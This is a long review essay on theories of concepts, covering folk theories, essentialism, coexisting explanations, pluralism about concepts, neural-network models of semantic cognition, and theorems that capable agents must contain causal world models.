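Preschoolers are supposed to believe that animals have hidden essences and cars don't, but this belief wouldn't help a child choose between a dog with a red collar and a foxhound, since both have a dog's essence equally. It therefore gives no reason to expect the opposite order. The study had only two pairs of topics for each domain, and Keil reports that some children objected to the teddy bears because they thought clouds couldn't have that shape. The study is better evidence that the ability improves greatly during the early school years than of where it starts.

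Children depend on other people for much of what they know. For example, some of the first animals many of them learn about are large African mammals, which they have never seen. In *The Baby in the Lab-Coat*, Faucher, Mallon and colleagues use this kind of dependence to object to Gopnik's comparison of children with scientists, which they think neglects how far human minds are designed to work in a social environment. Keil accepts the dependence but uses it to defend the comparison, because scientists depend on one another too.

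Such thin knowledge can shape concepts in one way that Murphy and Medin's argument calls for. Even a vague belief that a car's engine matters more than the bugs on its windshield gives some features more weight than others. The placeholder for an essence works similarly, since a child can leave the details of what is inside a tiger to a vet. But only the child's own beliefs, including the belief that vets know such things, can affect how the child classifies tigers.

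Thin knowledge can also help people act. A driver who knows nothing about brakes, but takes the car to a mechanic rather than a car painter, will probably get working brakes. Keil holds that a workable folk science should help people intervene more effectively and test hypotheses. Deferring to the right expert clearly helps people intervene. It less clearly helps them test hypotheses, because the driver can judge a diagnosis only by whether the brakes work afterward.

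Whether what remains counts as a theory depends on which parts of Gopnik and Meltzoff's definition one cares about. The belief that something in a hound's breeding makes it good at hunting is causal, goes beyond what anyone can see, and supports predictions about its puppies, but it is a weak explanation. Keil himself says that the broad framework theories people hold are "more like constraining orientations than serviceable explanations". They can still be causal models. Even without a mechanism, a causal link from breeding to hunting ability implies that breeding from good hunters should produce more of them, while giving a dog a red collar won't help. The word "theory" is therefore too strong if it means a worked-out mechanism, but reasonable if it means a rough map of causes. However, this still assumes that people have a single map, which not everyone accepts.

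### Theories or fragments?

Andrea diSessa, a physicist who became an education researcher, thinks people's everyday understanding of physics is a large collection of small ideas picked up from experience, such as that more effort produces more effect and that motion gradually dies away. Each idea is useful in some situations, and the situation determines which one comes to mind. On this view, people have no overall theory of physics for lessons to correct.

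Much of his evidence comes from long interviews. As *The People versus Behavioral Science* summarises them, people know about force and gravity, but when asked to explain concretely what happens to a tossed ball, they give an account quite different from the scientific one. We would also expect this if, as McCloskey thinks, people believe in a force that runs down. The two views differ over whether a person's mistakes are consistent. Someone who believes in such a force should use it to explain a tossed ball, a sliding puck and a child on a swing, whereas someone with a collection of fragments may explain each of them differently.

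In 2002 Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou reported that most of the Greek children they studied gave the word "force" one consistent meaning across a set of questions. Some, for example, thought of force as something inside big or heavy objects. diSessa, Nicole Gillespie and Jennifer Esterly ran a similar study in the United States in 2004 and could not confirm this consistency. When the researchers added new situations, the students changed their answers in response to details that would not have mattered if they had given "force" a single meaning. The same kinds of detail tended to change the answers in the same ways, so the answers weren't random, but they did not come from one small theory either. Keil cites this research as evidence that knowledge is often fragmented.

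The link between essentialism and mistakes about evolution suggests that folk biology is more coherent than folk physics. Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016), in *Bundles of Contradiction*, report that many people who did well in college biology still think evolution changes the essence of a whole species, with every animal tending to have offspring slightly better adapted than itself. This idea is wrong, but it is internally consistent and explains a great deal. The theory account can allow that people have something like a theory of living things but only rules of thumb about moving objects, though it would then cover fewer concepts than its founders hoped.

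### Two explanations for the same illness

People who do have a theory may have more than one. A person might explain giraffes' long necks by saying that God made giraffes that way, that they stretched their necks reaching for leaves, or that those born with longer necks left more offspring. Researchers call it explanatory coexistence when one person holds two or more such explanations of the same thing.

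Shtulman and Lombrozo describe a well-known example from Legare and Gelman's 2008 research in South Africa. Sesotho-speaking adults heard about an imaginary case of AIDS and judged how likely various causes were, including biological ones, such as unprotected sex or contact with another person's blood, and supernatural ones, such as witchcraft or the displeasure of ancestors. Most of the adults endorsed causes of both kinds. They also understood well how AIDS spreads, so a lack of biological knowledge doesn't explain why they endorsed supernatural causes.

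Endorsing both needn't be a contradiction. Somebody might believe that a virus made a man ill and that a jealous neighbour's witchcraft brought him into contact with it. In a causal graph, this would be a single chain:

witchcraft → infection → illness

A person who reasons like this has one theory with an extra cause at the beginning. Shtulman and Lombrozo agree that some people combine the two explanations this way, but they say many others switch between them instead, depending on the event or the setting, which is closer to having two theories. For instance, people may explain a death differently in a hospital than in a church.

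Some evidence suggests that people hold supernatural beliefs they would deny. In 2010 Eugene Subbotsky showed adults a wooden box in which a "magic spell" appeared to damage a stamp. All of them said it was a trick, but a third refused to put their driving licence in the box and two-thirds refused to put in their passport. These refusals could also be ordinary caution. The trick had apparently just damaged a stamp, and even a person who is 99% sure that the box is harmless gains nothing by putting a passport in it.

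### What happens to the old theory after science lessons?

The same question arises when the second explanation comes from science. In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked college-educated adults to judge as quickly as possible whether statements were true. Science and intuition agree on some of the statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and disagree on others, such as "the sun revolves around the Earth". People were slower and less accurate when the two disagreed in all ten subjects tested, from astronomy and genetics to fractions and waves. In a later study, science professors judged the counterintuitive statements more accurately than undergraduates did, but no faster.

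If learning astronomy had erased the belief that the sun goes around the Earth, that belief shouldn't slow people down when they judge statements about astronomy. But a delay could come from word association rather than a folk theory. People hear the words "sunrise" and "sunset" all their lives, and they may simply be slower to accept statements whose words seldom go together. Association can also lead people to wrong answers. For example, most people say that cows drink milk, though cows drink water.

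*Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations* (Shtulman and Legare, 2020) compared two predictors of how quickly and accurately 134 undergraduates judged whether statements such as "air has weight" and "bacteria have DNA" were true. One was how often a statement's subject and predicate occur together in language. The other was a set of ratings of whether the subject has the attributes that matter in the folk theory, such as moving by itself in folk ideas about life. Both helped to predict speed and accuracy, but the ratings explained three to five times as much of the variation.

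Word association is therefore at most a small part of the explanation. But the results are also consistent with diSessa's view, because one isolated idea, that living things move by themselves, would make people hesitate over algae and oak trees just as a whole theory of life would. Shtulman and Lombrozo concede that leftover pieces smaller than a concept could explain this kind of slowing. In one brain-scanning study, adults who correctly judged that a large ball and a small one fall at the same rate still showed activity in an area linked to detecting conflict. This suggests that they had to overcome something, but it doesn't show whether that was a theory or a single persistent idea.

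People with Alzheimer's disease provide more direct evidence, because they often give the childhood answer openly. Shtulman and Legare cite research in which patients defined life by movement, seldom mentioned plants as examples of living things, and said that wind, fire and clouds were alive. These answers fit together much as a four-year-old's do, which suggests that the childhood theory had been there all along. Some patients may instead have forgotten their biology and worked out a new answer from the most noticeable thing about animals, their movement. Even then, the childhood theory would be one that adults readily reinvent.

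This evidence counts against the last step in Gopnik and Meltzoff's account of how theories change, in which people replace the old theory. Shtulman and Lombrozo think conceptual change is often better described as "augmentation", in which people acquire a new concept and keep the old one because it is still useful. Many adults who have passed a thermodynamics course still think of heat as a substance that flows in and out of things. This is false, but it helps them work out that shutting the door in winter keeps a room warmer.

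Carey's claim that children acquire concepts they could not previously express mostly still holds, since a person can gain a concept without losing another. But the assumption that people then use only the new concept has to be dropped. An adult who calls an oak alive in a biology exam, but hesitates when rushed, may be using the word "alive" for two different concepts.

Coexistence also suggests another explanation for the link between children's self-control and their understanding of life and death. Self-control may have helped children build the new concept, or it may have helped them hold back the answer that the sun is alive, even though they understood no more than other children. Testing the same children over several years could help separate these explanations. Only if self-control helps children build the concept should self-control at age five predict how quickly their understanding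 improves later, after adjusting for their self-control at each later test.

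## Can concepts be theories, and are theories needed?

If one adult can have two concepts of life, we need a way to tell when two thoughts involve the same concept. On the strong version of the theory account, two concepts are the same if they play the same role in the same theory. Philosophers have objected that this makes concepts change too easily, that theories don't combine the way concepts do, and that some concepts have no theory to go with them.

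Keil's bolder claim, that a concept is itself a small theory, also had a circularity problem, because theories consist of beliefs and beliefs consist of concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that causal models can solve it. A causal model consists of features and arrows rather than beliefs, so the concept "bird" could be a graph in which wings and feathers lead to flight, and that graph could be part of the belief that birds lay eggs. But "wings" seems to be a concept too. If it is also a graph, its features need graphs of their own, and eventually there must be features that aren't theories.

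### Can a child and an adult disagree?

Suppose a girl thinks that spiders are insects, and her brother tells her they aren't. According to the holism objection, if every belief connected to a concept helps determine which concept it is, the two children have different concepts, because their beliefs about spiders differ. They then don't really disagree, because her claim is about what she calls spiders and his denial is about what he calls spiders.

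The idea that changing a theory also changes its concepts is especially awkward for anyone who compares children to scientists. To reject a theory for good reasons, a person has to conclude that one of its claims is false. But if her concepts changed along with her theory, she can no longer state the old claim, so she can't say what was wrong with it.

Gopnik and Meltzoff accept part of this conclusion and find it plausible that adults cannot fully understand young children. That may be true when a four-year-old says the sun is alive, but it is hard to believe when the subject is spiders, which brothers and sisters seem to argue about without difficulty.

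A better reply, which Carey adopts, separates what a concept refers to from its role in a person's thinking. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, explain the distinction with an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is. Likewise, the girl and her brother can think about spiders in different ways and still be disagreeing about the same animals.

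This reply works only if something besides the girl's beliefs connects her concept to spiders. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, think the connection depends partly on the outside world. On this view, her concept is about spiders because she got it by encountering spiders, or from people who had encountered them.

The reply works well for spiders but less well for the cases that interest Carey most. A child who calls the sun alive and denies that trees are alive seems to pick out different things from an adult, so their concepts may not share a reference. She might instead mean the same as the adult and be making mistakes, but it is hard to know what evidence would show which is right.

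Reference also can't explain everything people do. The girl expects a spider to have six legs because of what she believes, so psychologists still need to study conceptual roles, which differ from person to person. Machery (2009), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, doubts that psychology needs a rule for when two people have the same concept, because such a rule doesn't seem to explain anything. He is probably right about most experiments, which measure how people classify things and what they infer. But Carey's claim that children acquire new concepts requires a way to tell a new concept from a new belief about an old one.

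### The trouble with pet fish

People can understand thoughts they have never had before, such as the thought that a walrus has stolen an accordion. The usual explanation is that thought is compositional, which means the content of a complex thought depends only on its parts and how they fit together. Jerry Fodor and others have argued that whatever concepts are, they must combine in this way.

The standard problem case is "pet fish". People expect pet fish to live in bowls and eat flakes, but they don't expect this of pets or fish in general. A theory of pets and a theory of fish would therefore not be enough to produce the usual beliefs about pet fish.

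Prototypes don't combine neatly either. A goldfish is a good example of a pet fish but a poor example of a pet or a fish. Theories may do slightly better. Someone who had never seen a pet fish could reason that, since fish need water and pets live in houses, a pet fish must live in a container of water. But she would also be using what she knows about houses, and she couldn't work out by reasoning alone that pet fish are fed flakes.

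In 1995 Lance Rips proposed dividing a concept into a stable part, which combines with other concepts, and the rest of what a person knows about the category. The stable part can be as simple as a label. "Pet" and "fish" then combine much as words do, and a person can connect what they know about pet fish to the combination. Another reply is that people work out a combination's meaning from its parts only when they have no better information. For example, they would have to work out what a pet walrus is like, but they already know about pet fish.

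Laurence and Margolis distinguish two ways one concept can be related to another, which helps to show how a label could have a theory attached. One concept can contain another, as "dropped the accordion" contains "accordion", so that nobody can think the first without thinking the second. Concepts can also be connected by inference. A person can think "red" without thinking "colour", as long as she is disposed to infer that red things are coloured. If a theory of fish is connected to "fish" by inference, she can think about fish without going through the theory each time.

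Rips's reply is good, but it means giving up the claim that the concept is the theory. On his account, labels combine, and the theory is part of what the person knows about fish.

### Concepts without theories

People seem to have too few theories for every concept to need its own. A newspaper reader can wonder whether physicists have found the Higgs boson while knowing almost nothing about particle physics. Someone may have the concept "billiards" and know only that it is a British game that resembles pool. Most people have the concept "true" without a theory of truth.

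Carey argues that most concepts don't have their own theory. In 1985 she estimated that educated people who aren't scientists have about a dozen deep explanatory theories, each covering a domain as large as a university subject, such as psychology, economics or religion. A concept without its own theory belongs to one of these. "Billiards" might belong to the theory of what people do and why, though this theory explains very little about billiards in particular.

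Someone who thinks each concept is a theory could reply that even very sketchy knowledge counts as a theory, and Keil's work on the limits of people's understanding might encourage that reply. But if knowing that billiards resembles pool is enough, "theory" means no more than "belief". Carey's answer is better because it allows folk theories to explain some concepts much more than others. Prototype accounts have a similar problem, since it isn't clear what a typical truth would be.

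### Is there any such thing as a concept?

Machery's more radical explanation for why no account covers everything is that people usually have several concepts of the same category. Someone's knowledge of dogs might include a prototype, memories of Fido and Rover, and a theory of what makes dogs behave as they do. Machery counts each of these as a separate concept.

This depends on his definition of a concept as a body of knowledge that is stored in long-term memory and that people use by default in most kinds of thinking about something. His example is a sentence from Murphy and Medin, "A cheetah can outrun a man." This is false of a day-old cheetah or one with arthritis, but readers don't think of those. Some knowledge seems to come to mind regardless of context. In a 1982 study by Lawrence Barsalou, people were as quick to confirm that skunks stink after reading about a skunk under a willow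 as after reading about one that stank out the neighbourhood. But they were slower to confirm that a roof can be walked on when the sentence they had read wasn't about someone's weight on the roof.

Machery proposes that two pieces of knowledge belong to different concepts if using one doesn't make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgments and the person treats neither judgment as overruling the other. Someone may associate grandmothers with grey hair and also know that a grandmother is a parent's mother. These can belong to one concept, because the person would judge a dark-haired woman with a grandchild to be a grandmother, letting the family relationship overrule her appearance.

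Much of his evidence is that different experiments favour different accounts. People often judge inferences by similarity, as prototype and exemplar accounts predict. But when tree experts (landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers) judged inferences about trees, they often reasoned about possible causal mechanisms instead. The task can also matter, since thinking aloud seems to encourage people to classify by theory. Having little experience of a category seems to encourage them to rely on particular examples.

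These findings show that people use several kinds of knowledge, but most of Machery's opponents already accept that. Defenders of hybrid accounts think the prototype, the examples and the theory are parts of one concept. To show that they are separate concepts, Machery describes his research with Selja Seppälä, in which people read pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit", or a similar pair about whales being fish. Depending on the pair, 20% to 80% of people accepted both sentences.

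Machery calls this evidence tentative, and it is weak. The phrase "in a sense" encourages people to look for a way to agree. The word "fruit" has both a botanical and a culinary meaning, so somebody could accept both sentences while having a single concept of tomatoes. His other test might be more informative. If remembering that water is H₂O made people no quicker to recall that it is transparent, that would be better evidence of two concepts.

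Machery thinks that prototypes, exemplars and theories have little of scientific interest in common. He concludes that "concept" is probably a poor scientific category and that psychologists might do better to drop the word, and he compares this with a proposal to drop "emotion" for similar reasons. Researchers in the field haven't followed his advice. The 2024 glossary *What we mean when we say semantic*, produced by 52 researchers, quotes his warning that the word may damage psychological theories, but still includes "concept" among the 17 terms it defines. The warning may still be justified, since a shared definition doesn't guarantee that the things it covers have much in common.

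Laurence and Margolis accept the variety but keep the notion of a concept. They suggest that a concept is a representation that has no internal structure but is linked to several kinds of structure. "Tomato" could be a mental label linked to a prototype, to memories of particular tomatoes and to a botanical theory. This also fits the reply about pet fish, and it lets a child change her theory of spiders without losing her concept of them. But a label alone doesn't indicate what it refers to, so the proposal needs a separate account of reference. It also doesn't explain which kind of knowledge a person will use on a given occasion, which Machery says researchers have hardly studied.

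If either Machery or the pluralists are right, the theory account is incomplete. But neither view gives a reason to doubt that folk theories exist, and Machery even treats them as one of the basic kinds of concept.

### A network that learns without a theory

Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, challenge the theory account more directly by trying to explain the same findings without folk theories. They credit the theory account with inspiring ingenious experiments, but complain that nobody had described what a theory is in processing terms, how memory stores it, or how it affects learning. The complaint was largely fair at the time, but research on causal models has since answered part of it, at least by specifying what a learner should conclude from the evidence.

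Their alternative is a neural network, a computer program in which simple units pass signals to one another through connections of varying strength. Geoffrey Hinton described an early model in 1981, and David Rumelhart later simplified it. In the basic version, one set of input units represents eight plants and animals, such as a canary, a robin, a rose and a pine, and another set represents four relations: "is a", "is", "can" and "has". The output units represent properties. When the input units for "canary" and "can" are on, the network should turn on the output units for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

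Two layers of units with no assigned meaning lie between the inputs and outputs. The first layer receives signals only from the plant or animal, so its pattern of activity is the network's internal representation of a canary. The second combines this pattern with the relation. At first the connections are weak and random, so the answers are too. After each question, the program compares the answer with the correct one and uses a method called backpropagation to adjust every connection slightly to reduce the error. It goes through all the questions many times.

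To see what this does, we can leave out the second layer and suppose that one unit in the first already has a connection of strength 0.1 to each of four outputs: wings, feathers, beak and flight. If each output is 0.5 for a canary when it should be 1, the errors send a combined signal back to the unit of

4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2

A property that doesn't vary with the others, such as being yellow, would send back only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robin produces nearly the same signal for the four shared properties, so training pushes the canary and the robin towards similar patterns. Rogers and McClelland call this sensitivity to coherent covariation, meaning that properties that vary together across many things most influence how the network represents those things.

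This offers an answer to Murphy and Medin's example of the plum and the lawnmower. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, but so does nearly everything a person handles, which means the property doesn't help distinguish one group from another. Birds form a coherent category because their properties tend to occur together. The network can learn this without being given a theory of which similarities matter and without listing every correlation separately.

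The network can also give the same feature different weights in different categories. In one simulation, size distinguished trees from flowers but not birds from fish, while brightness distinguished birds from fish but not trees from flowers. The network learned to rely on size for plants and brightness for animals. At one stage of training, it also predicts that a pine has leaves, which it was never taught, because most of the plants in its training set have them. The Chapmans' students similarly saw a link between suspicious patients and odd eyes, though they had their expectations before the experiment began.

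How similar the network treats two items as being also depends on the relation in question. The plants can only grow, so the network treats them as very similar when the question is what they can do. Their differences matter more when the question is what they look like. The network may therefore extend a new ability to different items than it would a new colour. Four-year-olds were similarly flexible, using an animal's category to predict how it breathes but not what it weighs.

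Development follows from the same process. The network first separates plants from animals, because they differ in so many ways at once, then birds from fish, and only later the robin from the canary. Keil had observed a similar progression in children. Damage to the network tends to remove the finest distinctions first, as in semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. The folk-theory research described so far doesn't address this.

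The later merging of animals and plants into "living thing" is harder to explain, because the child has to bring together two groups she used to keep apart. Rogers and McClelland propose that the patterns change as the child learns about less obvious properties. A dog and a rose look and move very differently, but both grow, need water and die. Once the child has learned enough properties like these, the two groups move closer together. On this account she doesn't need to discover a new theory, because many small adjustments can add up to what looks like one.

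These simulations show that coherence, selective weighting and reorganisation aren't enough to establish that people have folk theories. They are weaker evidence that children learn as the network does, because the researchers chose the list of properties and specified which relation each question was about, whereas a child has to find out for herself that "can grow" is worth noticing. Rogers and McClelland say that they simplified the model for clarity. In response to their 2008 summary of the work, *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, Gary Marcus and Keil argued that the models were underconstrained and incomplete.

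### What the network leaves out

Defenders of causal models object more specifically that the network learns which features occur together but not how they cause one another. For example, a network trained on descriptions of vesks couldn't determine whether the substance causes the glow or the glow causes the substance, and it would wrongly treat the glow of a painted vesk as evidence of the substance.

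In Rogers and McClelland's approach, a network could learn about causes by observing events and predicting what happens when somebody acts on an object. But none of their book's 15 numbered simulations is in the chapter on causal knowledge, so the objection holds against the model they tested.

It is less convincing against neural networks in general. If the training included painted vesks, with the paint as one of the inputs, the network could learn that a painted vesk is no more likely than any other to have the substance. But someone with a causal model knows at once that strapping a lamp to a vesk is also no evidence about its blood, while the network would have to generalise from paint to lamps. Nothing in Rogers and McClelland's simulations shows that it would. With enough varied experience of people acting on things, a network might learn the general rule that an effect is weak evidence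 of its usual cause when somebody has produced it from outside, and children may learn the rule that way too.

Another problem is that the network needs many passes through its training data, whereas preschoolers work out which block is a blicket from a few trials. McClelland and his colleagues had found that rapidly training a network like this on a new fact damages what it has already learned, and proposed that the brain has a separate system for fast learning. The network can also handle a new object without changing its connections, by finding an internal pattern that fits the properties it is given and using that pattern to predict others, such as wings from feathers. That would help with a new bird, but not with a blicket, which looks like any other block.

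Rehder's finding is the hardest for an account based on covariation to explain. A few sentences about causes changed how his students classified Lake Victoria shrimp, although they had seen no examples from which to learn which features vary together. To do the same, a network would already have to encode what follows when one thing causes another, and apply this to newly described features. It might store that knowledge in millions of connection strengths rather than in a graph, but the knowledge would still do much of what psychologists expect a folk theory to do.

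## What would a machine need to have concepts of this kind?

The theory account implies that theory-like concepts give people at least six abilities, and we can test a machine for these much as researchers test children. Looking for a causal graph in a neural network's code wouldn't show whether it has such concepts, because the network stores what it has learned in connection strengths.

| What the machine must do | Where the requirement comes from | A possible test |
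|---|---|---|
| Represent hidden causes | People explain what they see by things they can't see, such as germs, beliefs and essences | A die keeps landing on six. Does the machine expect this to continue if someone repaints the die, but perhaps not if someone drills into it? |
| Separate observing from intervening | Luminous paint on a vesk is no evidence about its blood | A barometer falls before storms. Does the machine predict that pushing the needle down won't bring rain? |
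| Answer counterfactual questions | To explain an event, people work out what would have prevented it | Two neighbours each gave a plant enough water to keep it alive. Would it have died if one of them had forgotten? |
| Notice anomalies and revise | Theories change as counterevidence accumulates | A lamp stops obeying its switch. Does the machine look for a reason, and change its predictions when it finds one? |
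| Carry general causal rules to new cases | A framework theory covers things its holder has never met | Every lock of a certain make has needed two keys. Does the machine try two keys on a new lock of that make? |
| Choose informative actions | Children explore to find out which explanation is right | A lamp fails, and either the bulb or the fuse could be to blame. Does the machine try the bulb in another lamp? |

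Familiar examples are poor tests of a language model, because its training text probably includes many statements that barometers don't cause storms. Researchers who study children avoid this problem by using invented objects called "blickets", and a fair test of a machine would use invented objects too. It would also give people the same questions, because they often break the rules of causal models and wouldn't get full marks.

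The most basic of these abilities is distinguishing acting from observing. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, count any model that makes this distinction as causal. But they think standard causal graphs leave out much of what people do. Someone who knows how cups behave can guess how a bowl will behave because the two have similar properties, and this analogy is hard to express in a graph. So a machine with a separate graph for every object could still fail the test with the locks.

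A machine might also have theory-like concepts in one domain but not in another. Like a person, it could pass every test about magnets and fail most tests about illness.

### Would someone have to build the theories in?

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. He pictured that mind as a notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue that learning can't start from so little. Infants already expect objects to be solid and to persist, and they expect people to have goals. Lake and colleagues call this knowledge "start-up software" and think that machines need something like it, along with the ability to build causal models of new domains.

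One of the paper's main examples is Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. A neural network called the DQN learned to play it from the screen's pixels and the score. After 924 hours of play, it scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score, but they also learned slowly, and one had reached only about 46% after 231 hours. Two of its authors matched the professional's score after watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes and practising for at most 20 minutes.

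Speed alone doesn't show that people were using a theory. Lake and colleagues give better evidence, which is that players can pursue new goals. Someone who has learned Frostbite knows what the moves do, so they can also try to die as quickly as possible, finish with a score just under 300, or beat a friend by so little that the friend isn't embarrassed. The DQN would have needed retraining for each of these goals because it had learned only which moves raise the score.

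A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects and other games, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said that this was their point. The comparison shows that prior knowledge is valuable, but leaves open where a machine should get it. Lake and colleagues say that their argument doesn't depend on whether infants' early knowledge is innate or learned, and that a network might acquire such structure from related tasks. Language models have since made some progress in this direction. They apply knowledge from an enormous amount of text to each new task, and a user can give them a new goal in a sentence. The Frostbite comparison is therefore good evidence that a machine needs a lot of causal knowledge before it meets a new problem, but only weak evidence that engineers must put it there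 by hand.

### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that under certain conditions, an agent that keeps making good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Under those conditions, a machine could not do as well by using a cleverer kind of pattern-matching without any causal knowledge.

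In their set-up, an agent makes a decision and gets a payoff that depends on the decision and on the state of the world. The decision can't alter the part of the world that the payoff depends on, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis or a gambler bets on a horse. Someone then intervenes on the world and tells the agent what they did, but the agent can't practise under the new conditions. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls below the best possible average. The theorem applies to agents whose regret stays low after every simple intervention on any variable and every random mixture of such interventions.

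Vesks can show why such an agent's decisions reveal a causal model. Suppose a machine has to bet on whether a vesk will glow. A biologist announces that with probability q she will inject the animal with the substance, and that otherwise she will cover it in black paint, so that it can't glow. If the substance causes the glow, an injected vesk glows 80% of the time, and a machine that bets well should switch from "dark" to "glow" when

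0.8q = 0.5, or q = 0.625

If glowing causes the substance instead, an injected vesk glows 65% of the time, like any other, and the machine should switch when

0.65q = 0.5, or q ≈ 0.77

A machine can't tell these theories apart by watching vesks, so one that reliably switches at 62.5% must have some further information about the direction of causation. The proof uses the same idea on a larger scale. It finds the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes and uses them to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities for everything that affects the payoff, including variables the agent never sees.

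The reconstruction is exact if the agent always decides perfectly. If the agent's regret is small, the possible error grows in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may omit some weak causal links. The result also has rare exceptions, in which a cause changes how much the outcome varies but not its average, so the best decision stays the same. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to make good decisions after these changes.

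Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge these patients' risks well from the start, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do equally well. But the theorem assumes an agent that copes with every possible change to every relevant variable, and no doctor does that. In practice, the agents that matter are robust to fewer changes, and Richens and Everitt expect them to have learned part of the causal model. That seems likely, but the theorem doesn't establish which part.

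### Agents with many goals

In Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A world model here is a set of probabilities for what will happen next if the agent takes a given action in a given state. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must be able to pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each one must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query the agent about its choices can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

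√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 80% of attempts. We can estimate that rate by letting the robot choose between two goals. It can press a left-hand button and then pick up the cup at most k times in a fixed number of attempts, or press a right-hand button and then pick it up more than k times. The value of k at which it switches buttons shows roughly how often its gripper works. If δ is 0.1 and the robot can handle goals of up to 11 steps, the estimate will be within about 19 percentage points of the truth. With 101 steps, it will be within 6. An agent that only ever has to achieve something on the next step needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from its choices.

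They also tried the method on agents in an invented environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Others have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average across a set of test goals.

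All these theorems are about what information an agent's behaviour contains, and none establishes what form that information takes. A machine could look up its bets on vesks in a huge table that lists the right bet for every mixture the biologist could announce, and it would satisfy the 2024 theorem as well as a machine that reasons with a graph. Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

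The theorems also do not cover all six abilities. An agent can be good at many goals without knowing whether one feature of the present state causes another, so the 2025 result guarantees less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. Nayebi shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs a memory that separates histories with different likely futures. But different hidden causes can produce the same observations, so the agent may predict well without identifying the right one.

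Even perfect knowledge of what every action does may not answer counterfactual questions, as Nayebi also proves. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and stop everyone else from recovering. A trial that compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't would give the same result in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it only in the first case.

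People can use these theorems to argue for or against special design. Richens and colleagues think that the need for a world model removes a key reason to avoid an explicit one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 result while arguing for a language model trained specifically to predict how an agent's environment will respond. But one could equally conclude that nobody needs to design a world model, since any training that produces a general enough agent will also produce a world model. The theorems don't show which route is easier. They also don't guarantee that training will succeed, because an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined.

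### Can text teach causation?

Judea Pearl has argued that systems that only look for patterns in data can't learn what would happen if somebody intervened, however much data they have. Lange and Kording give the example that students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, presumably because able students finish quickly. More records of the same kind would confirm the correlation but wouldn't show whether a struggling student should work less. A language model that has only learned to predict text seems to be in the same position, since it has never acted on the world.

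Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive learning isn't the same as learning from observations alone. Text contains many reports of what people did and what happened next, from scientific articles to everyday accounts of debugging a program. If a chemist heats a powder and it turns blue, somebody who only reads about it still learns the result of an intervention.

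A sceptic could accept this and say that the model will still only repeat causal facts in its training text. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tested whether a passive learner could discover a causal link of a kind it had never seen. They trained a neural network to imitate an expert working with five variables, A to E, whose causal links differed in each round. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the action that would raise a target variable the most. In the training rounds, D never affected E, even indirectly.

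The researchers then let the network act for itself in rounds where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the link and used it, and its rewards were close to the best possible. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler strategies, such as relying on correlations or repeating whatever had given the highest value so far. Another test had ten variables, only five of which mattered in any round. The researchers told the network which five, and it experimented on the right ones even in combinations that hadn't appeared in training.

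Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It played a game in which one feature of an object, either colour, shape or texture, secretly mattered, and the player could experiment to find out which. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could still work out when the third one mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

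These results show that passive learners can do more than recite. They don't refute Pearl's mathematical point, because the data contained interventions and the learners could intervene for themselves during the test. The network also had favourable conditions, with an expert to copy, as many examples as it needed, and small graphs without loops. It learned a way of finding causes, but this doesn't help with a question on which nobody has run experiments and the machine can't run any itself.

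Children are often in a similar position. A four-year-old who blames germs for an illness is relying on what adults have said, and so, indirectly, on other people's experiments. The objection also now applies to only part of language models' training, since developers usually go on to reward the models for what they do. Lampinen and colleagues expect this kind of active training to produce more robust causal strategies than passive training does.

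### Theories written as programs

Other researchers prefer to write theories in a form people can read. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) argues that programs are a good format for concepts in general. Programmers can build complex programs from simple ones, programs can handle uncertainty, and each function specifies how changing its inputs would change its output.

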